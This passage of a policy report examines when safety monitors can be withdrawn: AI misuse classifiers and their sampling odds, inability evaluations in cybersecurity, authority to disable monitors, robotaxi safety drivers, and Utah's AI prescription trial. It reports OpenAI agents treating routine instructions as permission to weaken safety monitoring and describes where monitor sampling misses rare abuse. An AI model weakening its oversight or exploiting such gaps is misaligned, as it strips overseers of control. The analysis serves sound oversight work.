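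A company can also contest its model's systemic-risk status. The AI Act presumes that a model has this status if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Article 52 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets a company argue that its model is an exception. A company whose model the Commission has designated individually can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The experts who led the chapter's drafting wanted a rapid and reliable way to contest the presumption. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

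This route is a poor fit for a hazard that a company has designed out. Filtering the training data barely changes the amount of computing used for training, so the filtered model would still start with the status. Removing its knowledge of biological weapons would also leave the risks of cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control in place.

### What one classifier is for

Before dropping an AI monitor, a company needs to list what the monitor is used for, just as the owner of a gas detector does. One such monitor is a classifier, a program that scores conversations for signs that someone is seeking help with a biological weapon. Plans that Anthropic published in 2024 describe how several classifiers work together. Fast classifiers check the user's message and the model's answer as it is being written, and can interrupt the answer. Slower ones review conversations afterwards. A model that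 is cheap to run scans for anything suspicious, and a more capable model examines what the first one finds. Engineers use the results to help retrain the fast classifiers.

Suppose the company replaces its model with one trained on filtered data and has good evidence that the new model cannot give meaningful help with such weapons on its own.

| Use of the classifier | What remains | Decision |
|---|---|---|
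| Blocking dangerous answers | Little, unless users paste in papers or the model can search for them | Keep for those conversations and remove from the rest |
| Finding repeat abusers | Most of it, because a request still reveals what someone wants | Downgrade to a later scan of users' messages |
| Investigating incidents | Investigators still need the conversations, but can run a classifier on them afterwards | Keep the logs |
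| Reporting to authorities | Duties to report continue | Keep whatever supplies the facts |
| Measuring how often the hazard occurs | People still try, but successes should be close to zero | Downgrade to a sample that experts read |
| Improving other safeguards | The company's other models still need recent examples of attacks | Keep while any capable model is in use |

The company can estimate what it would miss because of the downgrades. If it scans a random tenth of conversations, and the classifier recognises every attempt it scans, the arithmetic is the same as for the 20-vial sterility test. The company would have about an 88 per cent chance of noticing someone who tries 20 times, but only a 10 per cent chance of noticing someone who tries once. Sampling is therefore acceptable for finding persistent abusers, but poor for finding a person who asks one careful question and then moves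 to another company's model.

The logs matter because investigators have little time. Under the EU chapter, a company must send an initial report describing the chain of events within ten days of learning that its model was involved in a death, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The European Commission warns that this information is often scattered or overwritten by the time a company hears about an incident. Keeping every conversation would intrude on users' privacy, so the company also has to decide how long to store conversations and who may read them.

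The expert sample is a design check on the filtering. If experts read 3,000 flagged conversations and find no useful help in any, then by the rule of three we can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. At 100,000 flagged conversations a year, as many as 100 could contain useful help, so the sample supports other evidence that the model lacks the knowledge but cannot replace that evidence.

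A clean record from the years when the classifier was blocking answers is even weaker evidence, since it shows how well the model and the classifier worked together. Before removing the blocking, the company should have skilled testers try to get dangerous help from the new model with the classifier switched off. For a small group of vetted users, it could then let the classifier score conversations without interrupting them, and gradually include more users if experts find nothing in the answers that would help someone cause harm.

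Other safeguards may depend on the classifier. OpenAI lists the number of successful attacks found by monitoring as possible evidence that a model's refusals are robust. If a company used that evidence to justify a different safeguard, removing the monitor would mean revisiting that decision, just as downgrading the hydrogen monitors affected the case for dropping post-accident sampling.

### How quickly an inability result goes out of date

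An evaluation that finds a model can't do something is evidence about that model when used with the testers' tools and techniques. OpenAI treats such a result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use existing models. The next model may be able to do the same task without those improvements.

Cybersecurity shows how fast this can happen. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no models with "Critical" capabilities, which in this field include carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Less than 16 months later, on 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule them out for a forthcoming model, Astra.

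The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. On 1 December the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which reports that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The network was hardened and contained no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never broken in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

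The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. So the result does not show that an ordinary user could break into a real company so easily. But switching off the safeguards is the right way to test an inability argument, which is supposed to hold without them. An argument made in May that models could not defeat a hardened network would have been out of date by December.

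The EU allows six months for replacing a reference model, which is most of that time. When a capability is advancing quickly, a finding that a model lacks it should expire when the company changes the model, gives it new tools or learns of a better way to use it, and otherwise on a fixed date. Until that date, the company can stop repeating the test on an old model that it no longer changes, but it should keep the test ready for the next model. The interval can be longer if the company removed the capability by filtering the training data than if the model lacks it by accident, because the company can check that it has filtered the next model's data too.

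### Who may switch a monitor off

In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. A company should therefore name the people who may authorise removing a monitor, and make sure that no agent has the passwords or permissions to remove one without their approval.

Public documents leave much of this authority unclear. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) combined the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with other public sources to describe a typical developer. They found nobody named as responsible for pausing or restricting a system, or for maintaining the access policy. One role could expand a model's use, but no role had a matching power to reduce it. The researchers acknowledge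 that companies may have assigned these jobs internally.

Carlucci and colleagues also note that code reviewers usually look at one change at a time. An engineer might exempt one type of file from monitoring, another might raise the score needed for an alert, and a third might shorten the time that logs are kept. Each change could pass review without anyone deciding to accept less monitoring overall. Someone needs to regularly compare the whole monitoring setup with the approved one.

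The companies have clearer rules for larger decisions, but neither company's policy has a separate procedure for retiring a monitor. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, approve each risk report and then share it with the board. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide and can act without it. A board committee can review their decisions, and the full board can reverse them. OpenAI's security rules also call for more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure, and for a way to undo those changes.

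Under the European Commission's chapter, a company can meet its requirement on responsibilities partly by giving an executive the job of supporting and monitoring risk management, as long as that person does not also run research or product development. The same separation would suit decisions about dropping monitors. The head of a product may know best how many legitimate biologists a classifier blocks, but also gains from removing it, so someone without that interest should have to agree. Either of them should be able to switch the monitor back on alone.

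## Withdrawing human supervisors from driverless cars and medical AI

A safety driver in a self-driving car and a doctor who checks an AI's prescriptions are both monitors who watch for mistakes and correct them. Companies are now withdrawing these monitors on the grounds that the machine has performed well so far, usually in comparison with people. In most cases nobody has designed the hazard out, so the car can still hit a pedestrian and the patient can still receive a harmful drug.

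By the earlier test, the hazard is only controlled, and the supervisor is part of the control. The company has no physical fix to inspect, such as a capped pipe, so it has to keep measuring how often things go wrong. Its record also goes out of date, because a software update can change how the machine drives or prescribes. Until the supervisor leaves, the record shows only how the machine and the human perform together.

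Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Alphabet, has used simulation to estimate how many collisions its human drivers prevented. In 2020 it published data on 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix with trained drivers on board and 65,000 miles without them. When a driver took over, engineers simulated what the car would have done otherwise. The cars made contact with another road user or object 18 times, and the simulations added 29 more contacts. Counting only the real contacts would have missed about 60 per cent of the total, although the simulated ones depend on assumptions about how other people would have reacted.

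### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) withdraws the driver in stages.

| Permit | Who supervises | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained driver at the wheel | Driver training and $5 million of insurance or equivalent |
| Driverless testing | Remote staff with a communication link to the car | The company certifies that the car can drive itself in a stated area, and has a plan for dealing with police and fire crews |
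| Deployment | Remote staff | The company submits test results and certifies that the car is safe for public use |

The state's Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether the company may carry paying passengers.

In 2025 the DMV proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each testing stage for ordinary cars. That may reveal that a system isn't ready, but it can't establish that a car is safe. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash are compatible with a crash rate as high as one every 17,000 miles, while American drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the company.

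### How Waymo decides, and its crash record

Waymo's safety staff judge a new version of the software against 12 criteria before it drives without anyone at the wheel. The criteria include predicted collisions, compliance with traffic rules, cybersecurity and the handling of problems in service. One test compares the car with a model of a human driver who is always sober and attentive. In reconstructions of fatal crashes that Waymo published in 2022, the model driver prevented 62.5 per cent of the collisions and Waymo's software prevented 75 per cent.

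After withdrawing human supervisors from its cars, Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers. A study by Waymo researchers, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers took human crash rates from the same areas and adjusted them for where the cars drove and for injuries not reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 39 to 99 per cent. By September 2025 the company had published results for a total of 127 million miles, which showed a reduction of about 90 per cent.

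This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people than average drivers on similar streets, since even the bottom of the interval is a large improvement. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it publishes the underlying data. The study left out freeways, and its human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic brakes.

Comparing Waymo's driverless cars with ordinary drivers doesn't measure the effect of removing the safety driver. For that, Waymo would have to compare them with its supervised cars, which might be safer still. A city that wants fewer injuries than it has now can accept the comparison with ordinary drivers, but a reviewer who wants to know what the supervisor contributed needs the comparison with supervised cars.

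Deaths are so rare that driverless cars have not yet driven enough miles for death rates to show how safe they are. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Waymo's cars have already been in fatal crashes, including one in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco. A fleet with any deaths needs more than 275 million miles, even if other drivers were to blame.

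Crash rates can also leave out dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In autumn 2025, the Austin school district reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses 19 times. Waymo recalled its software that December, although no child had been hit. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* mentions an earlier recall of more than 1,200 Waymo cars that could run into chains and gates. It also reports that a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV in Santa Monica in January 2026. The child's injuries were minor, and Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph.

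### Tesla's safety monitors

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. At the time, Texas did not require a permit like California's. In late January 2026, Tesla started offering rides in a few cars with no employee on board, while most of the fleet still carried one.

Federal rules require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. CBS News counted 14 for Tesla's Austin service between its launch and January 2026, two of which involved minor injuries. Almost all of that period came before the monitors began to leave, so the count is at best a baseline, and of little use as one without the number of miles driven.

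Tesla had asked regulators to keep parts of its crash reports confidential. Fuller versions released in 2026 show that remote staff were driving in at least two of the crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In July 2025, a monitor asked for help, and a remote operator took control and drove the car up a kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Both cars had a monitor on board and no passengers. If Tesla relies more on remote driving once the monitors have gone, it will depend on a safeguard that has caused crashes.

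In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, published in a newsletter critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) calculates from later federal data that the company's robotaxi crashes have risen faster than its robotaxi mileage. The removal of monitors could be the cause, but so could busier streets or new software. Separating these explanations would require crash and mileage figures for cars with and without a monitor, and the small numbers would still make the comparison uncertain.

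Tesla has also started using the Cybercab, which it designed without a steering wheel or pedals. Insider Monkey's *Tesla (TSLA)’s Driverless Cybercab Draws a Federal Safety Probe* reported in September 2026 that federal regulators had opened an investigation into the car after it began offering rides in Austin. If regulators found that the Cybercab needed a safety driver, Tesla would have to modify it, whereas an employee can get back into the company's older Model Y robotaxis.

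### What else the person in the car did

A safety driver can also close a door, move the car out of a fire engine's way, talk to a police officer or tell a passenger to fasten a seat belt. Waymo has divided this work among several groups. Support staff speak to passengers over the car's loudspeakers, and roadside crews collect stranded cars. Remote agents respond when the software requests help with a confusing scene, but they normally leave the driving to the software. In Atlanta, Waymo has paid food-delivery drivers to close doors that passengers left open.

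In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because it had no driver. Since July 2026, a change in California law has allowed police to send a notice of the violation to the manufacturer instead. The same law requires companies to give emergency crews a way to speak to remote staff and to keep cars out of an area when officials tell them to.

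Many cars needing help at once can overwhelm a remote team, but not safety drivers, who each supervise one car. Early in 2026, Waymo said it had about 70 remote agents on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is enough if the cars need help at different times. In December 2025, however, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Many cars sent requests for confirmation before crossing junctions, faster than the agents could answer them, and stopped cars blocked the streets. A company that replaces on-board supervisors with a remote team should work out how many cars one event could affect at once, and staff or program for that number.

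### When California put the drivers back

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A person in the driver's seat would probably have realised that someone was under the car.

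Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, but not its permit to test with a safety driver. It considered the cars an unreasonable risk to the public and said Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The DMV also said Cruise had not initially shown it the video of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and returned to the road in 2024 with people at the wheel. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December.

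The separate permits made this easy, because the DMV could restore the supervisors by withdrawing the later permits and keeping the first. But the DMV acted in response to an injury, and its decision depended on video that the company held. A regulator that withdraws supervisors should therefore make sure it can get the raw recordings after a crash, not just what the company chooses to show.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

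In December 2025, Utah began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic handle renewals of existing prescriptions. The system checks the patient's identity and prescription history, asks about side effects and other medicines, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances such as opioids. Excluding opioids is the closest the trial comes to designing out a hazard, but it works only if nobody can manipulate the software into bypassing the exclusion. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found weaknesses. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled drugs and that other safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

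Fortune (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and a state spokesperson later described the rule in the same way. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, is less strict. It requires doctors to review renewals for the first 250 patients in total before they go to the pharmacy, renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they go to the pharmacy, and then 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The office's director can amend these terms in writing, so the state may have tightened them later. The rule for each class seems to be the one in use, but the contract does not confirm it.

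The difference matters a good deal. If doctors found no errors in 250 renewals of one class, the error rate for that class could still be as high as

3/250 = 0.012

or 1.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At 20,000 renewals a year, that would allow 240 errors. The contract's list has 192 drugs in nine classes, so reviewing 250 in each would take 2,250 renewals. With 250 patients in total, some classes would get almost no scrutiny. Only five of the drugs are in the class that prevents blood clots, where a mistake can cause a stroke or serious bleeding. If patients renewed all the drugs equally often, doctors would see six or seven renewals from that class, and a clean record in so few is compatible with an error rate of more than a third.

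### What the reviewing doctors found

The 1.2 per cent limit does not apply because the record was not clean. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97 per cent of the time.

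The 97 per cent figure is biased in the AI's favour because the second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI. The second review could therefore raise the score but not lower it. To check for mistaken approvals as well as mistaken objections, Doctronic would also have to send some of the approved renewals to a second doctor.

The 91 per cent can reasonably be defended. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Doctronic and its doctors rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most, and the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents when it published its update about three months into the trial. But Doctronic's own physicians supplied the results, and the state has started an independent evaluation.

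The AI was more often too cautious than too ready to renew prescriptions. Doctors thought that 31 per cent of the cases it referred to them, or about 9 per cent of all requests, did not need referral. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That may help patients who would otherwise run out of medicine, but the reviewed cases came from the more cautious version, so doctors should restart the count of reviewed cases if Doctronic tunes it.

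The contract lists agreement with doctors as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. For Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98 per cent agreement in the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent in the next 1,000. Doctronic would have failed the first stage, even with the second reviewer's help. A fixed mark makes a poor result harder to explain away. With only 250 cases, though, a system with a true disagreement rate of 3 per cent would still pass the first stage about 13 per cent of the time.

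### The medical board's objection

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that nobody had consulted it beforehand, and argued that a renewal is also a chance to reassess a patient who might otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. This reassessment is, in effect, another use of the human monitor. The AI checks whether the drug still works but may not change the treatment, so a patient who would do better on a newer drug still needs a doctor. The contract partly addresses this by limiting the number of renewals between visits to a clinician.

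The state refused to suspend the trial. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. This answered the concern about safety in April well, but the board was also worried about what would happen once doctors stopped approving each renewal. Fierce Healthcare reported that the trial was still in this first phase about seven months after it began, but Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026), updated in July, tells patients that a doctor does not need to approve each renewal.

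The board's protest had some effect. The state set up a joint working group with the board, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that two drugs came off Doctronic's list. Nolla Health, whose AI began prescribing acne creams and gels in October, met the board before starting, and a physician chosen by the board oversees its reviews. Doctors check the prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients before they go out and those for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10 per cent of prescriptions a month. Even if doctors find no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be 3 per cent, which is more tolerable for creams whose usual side effects are redness and peeling than for a drug that prevents strokes.

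### What monthly sampling would catch

In the last phase of the Doctronic trial, doctors would review only a sample of renewals. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and doctors read 5 per cent of them, chosen at random. If one renewal in 100 is wrong, doctors have about a 40 per cent chance of finding a mistake among the 50 they read. If one in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, they have about a 5 per cent chance of finding one each month. Sampling can therefore show that the system has become generally worse, but it will usually miss a rare, serious fault.

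Doctors could improve the odds of catching errors by reading more of the renewals where a mistake would do the most harm, much as vets test cattle that have died or fallen ill. Under the contract, pharmacists can also see that a renewal came from an AI and refer it to a doctor, patients can ask for a human at any point, and Doctronic must report complaints and any harm it learns of. These reports may come from people who have already taken the wrong drug, so they can supplement review but not replace it.

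Bringing the doctors back would be legally simple. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and Doctronic would then lose its exemption from the law requiring a licensed prescriber. The exemption also expires after 12 months unless the state extends it, which it can do once. The contract doesn't tie either decision to an error rate or a kind of incident. In two newer trials, August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval before they reduce human oversight, so reaching a quota of cases is not enough by itself.

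### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, software that reports chest X-rays on its own when it classifies them as normal with high confidence and sends the rest to a radiologist. Danish researchers tested it on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four hospitals and published the results in *Radiology* in 2023. They used old images, so the test did not affect any patient's care, and compared the software's output with the judgement of specialist chest radiologists.

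The software recognised 99.1 per cent of the abnormal X-rays and missed only one of the 617 with critical findings. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal images and 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones. The error rate is much less reassuring among these 130 cleared images, which no radiologist would have read, because about one in 13 of them was abnormal.

The share of cleared images that are abnormal depends on how common abnormal X-rays are among the patients. Nearly three-quarters of these X-rays were abnormal. If the software performed equally well in a clinic where only a tenth were abnormal, it would clear about 253 of every 1,000 images, and fewer than one of those would be abnormal. Before a hospital stops reading the images the software would clear, it should therefore work out the error rate among those images for its own patients.

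The radiologists' original reports had identified only 72 per cent of the abnormal images and 93.5 per cent of the critical ones, so the software missed less than they did. But the comparison probably makes the radiologists look worse than they were, because a radiologist may leave out a finding that the patient's doctor already knows about, and the researchers would still have counted it as missed. The software would have saved the radiologists only about 8 per cent of their reading, because it classified so few images with high confidence.

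Oxipit recommends withdrawing the radiologist in stages, starting with an audit of the hospital's old images and then a period in which a radiologist checks the software's reports. Afterwards, a radiologist can reread a random sample of the images the software cleared. The hospital can also check which of those patients were diagnosed with lung cancer within the next year or two, since the radiologist may miss the same tumours as the software.
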